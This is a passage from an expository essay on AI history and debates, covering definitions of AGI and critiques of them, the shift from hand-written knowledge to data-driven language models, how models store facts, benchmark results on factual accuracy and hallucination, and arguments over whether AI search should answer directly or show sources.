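| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | The work people pay for changes |

Legg began pursuing the goal in industry in 2010, when he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In 2015 its researchers published a single program design that learned 49 Atari video games with the same settings, though they trained a separate copy for each game. OpenAI, founded the same year, made safe and beneficial AGI its stated mission. Its definition of AGI, the last in the table, is close to Nilsson's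 but stricter, because Nilsson asked only for acceptable work.

### Search as a route to the same place

Larry Page came to general intelligence from the search-engine side of the debate. In a 2000 interview, published in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, he said, "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google." He thought the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web, understand exactly what the user wanted, and give the right answer. Page admitted that Google was nowhere near this, but he thought it could get closer gradually.

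At Stanford in May 2002, Page said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving all of AI. In the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), Page reasons that search means "you can answer any question, which means you can do basically anything".

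People can phrase almost any intellectual task as a question, so a search engine that answered every question well could also do much of the work of Nilsson's paralegal, proofreader and programmer. Answering "When did the *Titanic* sink?" takes only a stored fact, but answering "Was the captain to blame?" requires weighing evidence, and answering "What should my letter to the insurance company say?" means writing the letter.

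If Page was right, people who wanted a better search engine and people who wanted general intelligence were working towards the same technology. They could still disagree about whether it should show its sources and whether it should act. "Basically anything" was an exaggeration, because some tasks, such as mending a roof, take more than a perfect explanation.

McCarthy worried that demand for useful products was drawing people away from human-level AI, while Page expected a series of useful products to lead to it. Google's advertising income later paid for a lot of general AI research, including DeepMind's after Google bought the company in 2014. This supports Page's view that a product can finance the larger goal, but it doesn't show that improving search alone would have been enough.

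Page expected such a machine to require "a lot of computation" but not so many clever algorithms. He noted that human DNA takes up about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than a modern operating system, and concluded that the brain's basic program probably isn't very complicated.

### Testing a system with no defined purpose

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system designed to do everything. Engineers normally specify what a product is for and the conditions under which it should work, such as a drug's approved use or a bridge's maximum load, and then test it under those conditions. AGI has no such limits, so Gebru and Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Much of their paper traces the goal of AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, but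 the engineering argument doesn't depend on that history.

The argument has a statistical basis. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, or about 1 per cent after 300 tests. But this holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Testers can collect a reasonable sample of chest X-rays for a program that reads them, but they can't collect a comparable sample of everything anyone might ask a general-purpose assistant.

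Defenders of general systems can reply that society already relies on people, who are general intelligences, and tests them one job at a time. A medical board tests a doctor only on medicine. Similarly, a hospital that wants a general model to summarise patients' notes can test it on that task. A narrow purpose also doesn't guarantee safe use, as McCarthy showed when he asked MYCIN about cholera.

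The comparison with doctors is only partly reassuring. An exam can be short because examiners know a lot about how people learn and what mistakes they make. Someone who can explain a difficult diagnosis can almost certainly count the patient's fingers, but an AI system that can do the first may fail at the second. Testing each use separately also reveals little about what the system might do in uses nobody examined. Gebru and Torres therefore have a strong case against declaring a general system safe for every purpose, but a weaker one against building general systems and approving them for particular uses.

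### A goal without a definition

*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, objects to AGI as a goal for the whole field. The paper describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, since researchers who use the same term may want different things. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when people rely on a system's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it should do and for whom. The paper recommends that researchers set more specific goals, pursue several of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

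Supporters of AGI had conceded part of this long before. Adams and colleagues wrote that their workshop began without a well-defined starting point or an agreed target, and that there were nearly as many designs for AGI as researchers. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a detailed measure to be practical at that stage. But they concluded the opposite, that scattered groups needed a rough shared goal to compare results and work together.

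McCarthy had a more general answer to demands for a definition. He thought trying to define an approximate concept precisely was a waste of time. He observed that nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay certainly climbed it in 1953.

This works well for a research goal, because people can work towards a goal without knowing exactly what counts as reaching it. It works less well when money or legal rights depend on exactly when the goal is reached. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology after OpenAI reached AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is a measure of business success rather than general intelligence.

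### Whether anyone would notice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different objection in a 2025 essay for their publication AI as Normal Technology. They argued that even an agreed definition of AGI wouldn't make it a milestone. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone, because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use had immediate consequences. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected no particular level of ability to separate AGI from earlier systems. They also expected its economic effects to take decades to appear, as they had with electricity and computers, because companies would first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work.

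They also pointed out that "humans are a moving target." When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. A system could therefore pass the employment test on the jobs of 2005 without putting most people out of work.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Nilsson's proposal. He asked whether machines *could* do a job, regardless of whether employers had replaced anyone. He also proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do, which can rise gradually without ever reaching a dramatic threshold. The objection applies more to companies and governments that treat AGI as the finish line of a race.

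The forecast of slow adoption is less certain. A general-purpose system might help a company write the software and train the staff it needs to use the system, whereas electricity couldn't help factory owners redesign their factories. That could shorten the delay, although managers would still have to agree to changes and governments would still have to write new rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor discussed o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to search the web and use other software while working through a problem. They imagined a much more competent system with the same design. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and run it, as Nilsson's general programs were supposed to do. They accepted that such a system might meet some definitions of AGI, but they expected it to fail badly at many real-world tasks. They noted, among other limits, that it couldn't learn new skills from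 experience unless its developers updated its training. An employer could give it instructions but couldn't count on it to get better at the job, so it would lack much of what Nilsson meant by "educable".

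## Must knowledge be written down, or can it be learned?

In the 1950s McCarthy wanted to tell a machine what it should know, while Turing wanted to educate it. MYCIN and Cyc followed McCarthy's approach, using knowledge that people wrote out by hand. From about 2000, programs that learned from large amounts of text began to beat hand-built ones at one language task after another. By 2020 a program that had only learned to predict words could answer thousands of trivia questions without looking anything up.

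### More text or better methods

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two of the Microsoft researchers behind AskMSR, wanted to improve a grammar checker. They first tried giving existing learning methods much more data instead of designing a better method, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001).

The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as *then* and *than*, or *principle* and *principal*. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They tested four learning methods on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that were not in the training text. The simplest method looked only at the one word on each side of the gap.

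All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same amount of accuracy. The methods also became more alike. When one of two methods made a mistake, the other was right 26 per cent of the time after a million words of training and 16 per cent of the time after a billion. Letting the methods vote, a standard technique, raised accuracy with small amounts of text but lowered it slightly with the largest. Banko and Brill suggested that the field put more effort into collecting data and less into comparing methods on small samples.

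Banko and Brill pointed out that their task had an unusual advantage, because any well-edited text already contains the writer's correct choice of *then* or *than*. For most language problems at the time, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, experts had to label the examples by hand. Banko and Brill tried to avoid this by having their program label new text itself and learn from the labels it rated most certain. On *then* and *than*, adding 100 million self-labelled words raised accuracy from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent, but with 500 million it fell to 95.9 per cent. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8 per cent.

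Text that the program had labelled itself therefore helped only up to a point, while correctly labelled text kept helping. When the task is to predict the next word, all text is correctly labelled, because the answer is the word that actually comes next.

### Counting two trillion words

Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* introduces next-word prediction with the phrase "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A reader might expect *blue* or *clear*, but not *refrigerator*. Early language models made such predictions by counting n-grams, which are short sequences of n words.

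Translation programs used these counts to choose fluent wording. One part of the program estimated how well an English sentence matched the French original, and the language model estimated how likely that sentence was to appear in English. The program multiplied the two estimates and chose the sentence with the highest result. "Strong tea" and "powerful tea" might match the French equally well, but "strong tea" would score higher because English writers use it far more often.

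Counting has an obvious weakness. Most long sequences never occur, even in a huge collection of text, and a count of zero would rule out many perfectly good sentences. The best remedy, Kneser-Ney smoothing, sets aside some probability for unseen sequences and shares it out carefully, which takes a lot of computation. At Google, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, proposed a much cruder rule and named it "stupid backoff":

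- If the whole sequence occurs in the text, the score is count(context + word) / count(context).
- If it doesn't, drop the first word of the context, try again, and multiply the result by 0.4.
- If no context is left, the score is the word's share of all the words in the text.

The team's patent application, also titled *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), includes a collection of three lines: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Of the ten words, four are *rose*, four are *a* and two are *is*.

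Suppose the program is scoring *is* after "a rose". "A rose" occurs four times and "a rose is" once, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25. For *is* after "the rose", the program finds no "the rose is", so it drops *the*. "Rose" occurs four times and "rose is" once, so the score is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. For *rose* after "rose is", the program finds neither "rose is rose" nor "is rose", so it backs off twice, to *rose* alone, and the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 4/10 = 0.064.

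These scores are not true probabilities. In this collection, "a rose" is followed by *is* once and by the end of a line three times. The scores for those two outcomes already add up to one, so any score for a third takes the total above one. This does little harm in translation, because the program only has to pick the sentence with the higher score.

Stupid backoff was crude, but many computers could apply it at once, each to its own share of the counts. Brants and colleagues used up to two trillion words and punctuation marks, and stored as many as 300 billion n-grams. As the collection grew, stupid backoff came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing. With more text, fewer sequences are missing, so it matters less how a program guesses about the missing ones. Researchers still compare modern systems with stupid backoff, as in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across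 Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025).

### "Follow the data"

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) turned results like these into a general argument. They asked why computers had done better at translation and speech recognition than at seemingly easier tasks, such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence. They answered that millions of examples of translation and transcription already exist because people produce them every day for their own reasons, whereas hardly anyone labels parts of speech unless a researcher pays them.

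"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that a program with enough examples could often memorise them instead of finding general rules. One case it cited was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same method worked badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions.

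Hand-written knowledge looked prohibitively expensive by comparison. Project Halo had encoded part of a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it, at a cost of $10,000 per page. Halevy and colleagues noted that nobody could pay this for the web's trillion pages. Doing so would have cost $10 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the whole world produced in a year. Much of the web is repetition or advertising that nobody would want to encode, but even a millionth of it would have cost $10 billion, about fifty times what Cyc cost in forty years.

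The article set off an argument among bloggers. In a post with the same title, Tunkelang (2009) passed on one critic's complaint that Google itself depended on structure that people had added to the web, namely the tag that links one page to another. The critic was right that Google's ranking could not have worked without these links, which shows that useful data is rarely raw. However, people added links because they were useful to readers, and Google got them for free, so the example doesn't make it any more affordable to pay experts to encode knowledge.

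Later events exposed a bigger weakness in Halevy and colleagues' advice that researchers rely on the words people already use. They had argued that abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. But the neural networks behind today's language models turn each word into a long list of numbers, most of which have no simple meaning. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, which lets the networks generalise. For example, a neural network can connect "Dante was born in Florence" with "the poet's birthplace was", which a counting program cannot do.

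*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a program that predicts text using only counts of sequences of any length in five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicted the next token correctly 47 per cent of the time. Combining it with neural models improved those models, so the counts were still useful, but nobody has built a good chatbot from counts alone. Although Halevy and colleagues were right about how much data would matter, they were wrong about the best way to represent it.

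### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued from the history of AI that general methods that use more and more computation eventually win by a large margin. The two methods he had in mind were search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build what they know into a program, which is satisfying and improves it at once, but that the gains later level off. As computation gets cheaper, someone overtakes them with a simpler method that uses more of it. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how masters understand the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants who used their knowledge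 of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to entrants who used statistical methods that did much more calculation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that human ingenuity was still needed, but now went into designing the network. The networks that succeeded in vision use a design called convolution, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. People knew that a cat in the left corner is still a cat in the right corner, and built this into the network so that it wouldn't have to learn it. Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few ideas that survive in modern vision systems.

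Brooks's objection limits the lesson without overturning it, because the remaining human contribution is one general assumption about images, not a list of facts about cats. Sutton's choice of examples is a more serious problem. A program can practise games or transcription and measure its progress, because a game has a winner and a transcript is right or wrong. In a 2025 post that reprinted the essay, DeLong (*HOISTED/CROSSPOST*) asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply, and what researchers should do about the rest, but nobody has a general answer.

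Language models are also an awkward case for Sutton. They use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommended, but they learn mostly from what people have written. He wanted programs that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," and language models contain facts that people discovered, such as where Dante was born.

### How prediction stores a fact

When a language model in training reaches the words "Dante was born in", it converts them into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic that use its weights. The last layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

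If the only candidates were Rome with a score of 3, Florence with 2 and Paris with 0, the three powers of e would be about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Rome would get 71 per cent, Florence 26 per cent and Paris 4 per cent, after rounding. But the next word in the training text is *Florence*. The training program measures the error as −ln(0.26), or about 1.35. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect this error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. If repeated training raises Florence to 90 per cent, the error falls to about 0.11.

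Storing Dante's birthplace was one way for the model to predict the sentence better, though nobody told it to record the fact. A fact that appears in thousands of documents gets thousands of these small adjustments, while a fact that appears once gets very few, and later adjustments for other sentences may undo them.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues traced certain facts to the middle layers of a model. After they changed weights there, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt.

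Still, a fact in the weights doesn't behave like an entry in a knowledge base. If Cyc or Google's Knowledge Graph stores a link between a mother and son, a program can start with either person and find the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of famous people, then the famous children of those parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time and the child only 33 per cent. People write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother much more often than they start with her and mention him, and the model had learned the fact mainly in that direction.

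### Testing what models remember

Around 2019 researchers began to ask whether a language model could replace a knowledge base. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) noted the advantage that no one has to design a schema, label examples or decide in advance which relations to include.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (2019) converted stored facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly each model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. The larger version of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, performed best. On 305 questions from a reading test, the right word was among BERT's first ten choices 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for a system trained specifically to extract answers. BERT had no special training for the task and could not look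 anything up.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, and some of the guesses were easy. A person with an Italian name, for example, can be guessed to have been born in Italy. *CoLAKE* (2020) gives results for the smaller BERT before and after other researchers removed the easy questions. On a broad set of facts, BERT's first choice was right 32.5 per cent of the time before and 23.3 per cent after. On dates and places of birth and death, its score halved from 11.4 to 5.7 per cent. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that such models often completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with *fly*.

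However, the test could miss facts that a model had stored, because Petroni and colleagues used one wording for each kind of fact and a different wording sometimes worked better. They therefore regarded their scores as a lower limit on how many facts a model had stored.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) set a harder test, which they called "closed-book question answering". They trained a Google model called T5 to answer ordinary questions with no documents to consult. Their largest model, which had about 11 billion weights and extra training on names and dates in Wikipedia, answered 60.5 per cent of the questions in the main test on TriviaQA, a collection by quiz enthusiasts. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) reports scores of roughly 17 to 33 per cent for versions of T5 with under a billion weights. Size probably accounts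 for much of the difference, though the smaller models lacked the extra training.

Some of these answers may have come from the training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that about 30 per cent of the test questions in three popular collections had a near-duplicate in the training set. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that another model, BART, had trouble both retaining the details of passages it had trained on and using what it did retain to answer questions.

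OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, could answer questions without further training on practice questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead placed 64 example questions and answers before each new question. They compared the results with those of a much smaller system that could consult Wikipedia, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020).

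| System | What it could consult | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion weights | Nothing | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Nothing beyond the 64 examples | 71.2% | 29.9% |
| Retrieval system, about 0.4 billion weights in the part that writes answers | 21 million passages from Wikipedia | 68.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-3 narrowly beat the retrieval system on TriviaQA but lost badly on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Quiz facts appear all over the web, so a large model's training data repeats them many times. The answers in Natural Questions are often details that appear in one Wikipedia article and few other places. T5 also beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions, despite being sixteen times smaller, probably because Roberts and colleagues had trained it on similar questions.

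### Looking things up before answering

The retrieval system in the last row keeps most of its facts outside its weights. One network converts the question *x* into a list of numbers and finds the passages *z* whose own lists match it best. A second network reads the question with each passage and estimates the probability of each possible answer *y*. The system then combines the estimates:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

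Here p(z|x) is the weight the system gives to a passage, and p(y|x,z) is the probability of the answer after reading that passage.

For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the system might find two passages. An encyclopaedia article about Canberra gets a weight of 0.8, and a tourist guide to Sydney gets 0.2. After reading the article, the second network gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.05. After reading the guide, it gives Canberra 0.3 and Sydney 0.6.

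- Canberra: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- Sydney: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16

The remaining 0.06 goes to other answers. If the system had weighted the passages the other way round, Canberra would have scored 0.42 and Sydney 0.49, and the system would have wrongly answered Sydney. Good retrieval therefore matters as much as good reading. Lewis and colleagues trained both steps together on questions and answers, so the system learned which passages were useful even though nobody had labelled them.

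People can also update such a system without retraining it by replacing the text it searches, which isn't possible with a model that relies on its weights. Lewis and colleagues asked it about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 edition. When the edition didn't match the year of the leaders, it got 12 per cent or less.

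Simpler arrangements work too. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) paired a language model with an ordinary search program, without further training. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that relevant passages significantly improved BERT's factual scores in those experiments. Most current chatbots work more like this, with a search program finding pages that the model reads as part of its prompt.

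### How accurate models are now

*Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions that each have a single correct answer and are deliberately hard for models such as GPT-4. GPT-4o answered 38 per cent correctly from its weights. In March 2025 OpenAI reported in *New Tools for Building Agents* that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 per cent.

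This comparison slightly favours search, because the question writers had to find each answer on the web first, but the gap is too large to explain that way. Later models remember more. On Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite, published in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76 per cent on questions it had to answer from memory and 84 per cent on a different set that it could research. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact scores will date quickly.

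A model that has learned more facts can still be unreliable about those it hasn't learned. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53 per cent, but it gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of the remaining questions instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, that is about 53 right answers, 41 wrong ones and 6 refusals.

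Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave two reasons for this. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model will probably not retain it, but it has learned what birthdays look like and can produce a plausible one.

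The second reason is how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 75 per cent confident, and deducting three points for a mistake. The same guess would then be worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average. IBM's Watson played under a similar rule, since a wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* cost money.

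Accuracy scores can mislead because they treat a wrong answer the same as a declined question. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Most people would rather consult the newer model, even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

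Search reduces the need to guess but doesn't remove it. The right page may not exist, the search may return an outdated one, or the model may misread what it finds.

### What people still write by hand

People still compile large stores of facts by hand. Volunteers and their programs maintain more than 100 million entries in Wikidata, a public knowledge base related to Wikipedia. An editor who finds a wrong date can correct it in one place and attach a source. Correcting the same date in a model's weights is much harder, and the edit may affect other facts. A company that needs an exact list of its products and prices has the same reason to prefer a database.

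Calculators are still used for a different reason. A language model can learn a lot of arithmetic from examples, but a calculator applies rules that give the right answer for every number it can hold. Developers now often let a model write and run a short program, so the model specifies the calculation and ordinary software carries it out.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined learning with hand-written rules. It worked in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so that a small program can check that every step follows from the rules. AlphaProof learned to propose steps by attempting millions of problems, and the hand-written checker rejected any steps that were invalid. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems with proofs in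 ordinary English. Models can evidently find proofs without a checker, but readers still need one to trust a long proof without following every line.

A checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

In all three cases people can say exactly what counts as correct, and mistakes are serious enough to justify the work. Outside such areas, learning has largely replaced hand-written knowledge. Lenat had argued that a program needs hand-written common sense before it can work out whom *they* refers to in a sentence about police and demonstrators. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 273 puzzles of this kind, and it got about 88 per cent right with no examples to guide it. Nearly half of the puzzles had appeared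 in its training text, but its score was only slightly lower on the ones that had not. GPT-3 learned to read without any of the rules written for Cyc, which never learned to read on its own.

In one sense GPT-3's knowledge was written down too, by hundreds of millions of people writing for one another. They left out what they assumed readers knew, but enough of that common sense was implicit in how they used words for a program to pick it up. How much a system should keep in its weights and how much it should look up remains unsettled. A model needs some knowledge to understand a question and judge a source, but nobody can easily inspect, date or correct the facts it relies on from memory.

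## Should a search system answer or show sources?

Around 2020, once language models could write fluent answers, researchers began to argue over whether a search system should give those answers or keep sending readers to sources they could check.

### One model in place of the index

In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), four researchers at Google, started from the idea that people with a question want to consult an expert but usually have to settle for a search engine. Like Page, they linked the ideal system to general intelligence. They thought a machine with an expert's real understanding would probably require AGI, so they aimed only for answers as good as an expert's. They presented the paper as a research proposal, not a plan for a Google product.

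Search engines had worked in much the same way for decades:

1. **Index.** The program records in advance which words appear in which documents, much like the index of a book.
2. **Retrieve.** It looks up the words of a query and collects documents that might be relevant.
3. **Rank.** It scores each of these documents and puts the best ones first.

A traditional index treats words as strings of letters without meaning, so a search for "car" misses a page that mentions only "automobiles" unless the program adds synonyms to the query. By 2021 many search systems also used neural networks to match queries and documents by meaning, but these networks still relied on an index. Metzler and colleagues wanted to replace indexing, retrieval and ranking with one model. Training the model would replace building the index, and running it would replace retrieval and ranking.

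An ordinary language model learns which words go together but not which document they came from, so it can state that the sky is blue but can't name a page that supports the claim. Metzler and his team called such models "dilettantes" for this reason. They proposed a "corpus model" that would also learn an identifier for every document and could take in or produce these identifiers as well as words. The same model could then answer a question, list relevant documents, or summarise a document given only its identifier.

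"Rethinking Search" used the example question "What are the health benefits and risks of red wine?" A search engine returned relevant pages with short extracts. A language model wrote a clear answer but gave no sign of how reliable or complete it was. The corpus model the paper proposed would set out the evidence on both sides and cite sources for its claims, as a good Wikipedia article does.

Nobody knew how to build such a model for the whole web. Every new page would need its own identifier, so the model might have to keep growing, and learning about new pages might require further training. Citations were another difficulty. A second program could add them after the first had written the answer, but the sources might not match the text. Metzler and colleagues expected better results from a model that learned to write and cite together, though they thought it would be harder to train.

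### Sixteen ways to search

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington thought the whole plan was a mistake. In *Situating Search* (2022), they made a technical objection and a more general one about why people search.

The technical objection was that a language model learns only the form of language, or which words tend to appear together, and can't learn from form alone what the words mean. Shah and Bender argued that when a model gets a sum right, it has only happened to put together suitable pieces of its training text. They therefore regarded reasoning as something language models weren't designed to do, rather than as a problem the models had yet to solve.

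This objection is weaker than it used to be. Models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and because the problems were new, the models couldn't have copied the proofs from their training text. People still disagree about whether such a model understands mathematics, but its supposed lack of understanding no longer reliably predicts which questions it will get wrong.

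Shah and Bender considered their other objection more important. They used a scheme by the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and his colleagues, which describes a search with four either-or questions:

- Is the person looking for something in particular, or scanning what is there?
- Do they want to select an item, or to learn?
- Can they specify what they want, or will they only recognise it when they see it?
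- Do they want the information itself, or a description of what information exists?

These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies, and people often switch between them during one search. Shah and Bender accepted that a conversational program could handle simple lookups, though they worried about dangerous ones, such as asking how much alcohol someone taking OxyContin can safely drink. They expected it to do much worse with most other strategies.

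When a tenant searches "Who can help me avoid being evicted?", the relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and businesses that prey on people in trouble. A single answer written from these pages may draw on any combination of them, and the tenant never sees the full range of help available. Likewise, someone buying a mattress may not know what one should cost, or which features matter, until they have looked at several.

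Bender described a similar experience of her own to UW News (2022). In March 2020, a friend needed medical attention but was afraid of catching COVID-19 at a hospital. Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse, saw a University of Washington phone number in one of the extracts, and passed it on. After a long wait on hold, the friend turned out to have the wrong medical plan, so the nurse couldn't help. Bender thought that a person would have asked about the plan first, and that a plain list of links would have made the different plans easy to spot.

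The extract that misled Bender came from an ordinary search page, before Google had added a chatbot. Her story is therefore good evidence that an answer can mislead when a system removes it from its context, but weaker evidence against language models in particular. Unlike a list of links, a chatbot could ask about the friend's medical plan.

Shah and Bender wanted systems that would improve on existing search engines by supporting all sixteen strategies, making clear where information comes from and helping people become better at judging sources. They also wanted search to be free of advertisers' influence. Shah told UW News that "do your own research" is dangerous advice, because most people don't know how and click on whatever confirms their existing beliefs. A list of sources mainly protects readers who are able and willing to compare them.

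### A model that writes from linked pages

Three Stanford researchers, Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia, had already suggested a compromise. Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (2021) starts with a language model that gives 1891 as the year of Stanford's founding. Stanford was founded in 1885 and enrolled its first students in 1891. A doubtful reader could ask for the source, and the model might name the university's website. But if the model produces the citation in the same way as the answer, the reader has no more reason to trust the citation than the answer.

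The three researchers wanted to keep the index but use language models to match queries with pages by meaning. The system would then extract passages from the best pages, or combine them into an answer, with a link for each claim.

They illustrated this with a question asking which member of the Baseball Hall of Fame had been the most valuable player in a game umpired by Red Flaherty. Answering it takes three Wikipedia pages. Their system would name Sandy Koufax and link separately to evidence that he entered the Hall of Fame, that he was the most valuable player of the 1965 World Series, and that Flaherty umpired in that series. One of their programs had recently raised the accuracy score on a test of questions that draw on several pages from 15 to 57 per cent.

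Stanford HAI also estimated that adding an updated page to the index would take a few milliseconds, while training GPT-3 had probably cost more than $10 million. The operator can delete a page from the index if it turns out to be false or someone has a legal right to its removal, but nobody has a reliable way to delete one page's contents from a model's weights.

Companies have mostly followed this approach, known as retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, place a written summary with links on many results pages, usually at the top. Its AI Mode replaces the usual results with a conversation. Both answer people directly, as Metzler wanted, but they still depend on finding web pages through the kind of index he planned to abolish.

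Keeping the index makes accurate citations possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's sentence agrees with the page it cites, or that anyone will check. It also largely fails to address Shah and Bender's second objection, because the reader still starts with a single answer composed by the model.

### A catalogue or a mind

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) objected to thinking of a model as an expert at all. It argued that large models are a way for people to use what other people have written, like print, library catalogues and web search, rather than intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors,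 wrote on his website that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

A library catalogue only helps people find texts, but a model can also rearrange and rewrite them. Farrell and colleagues compared this rewriting to the way a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. They expected a model to be most accurate about situations common in its training data and least accurate about rare ones. If so, a tenant with an unusual lease should be more careful with a model's answers than a tenant with a standard lease.

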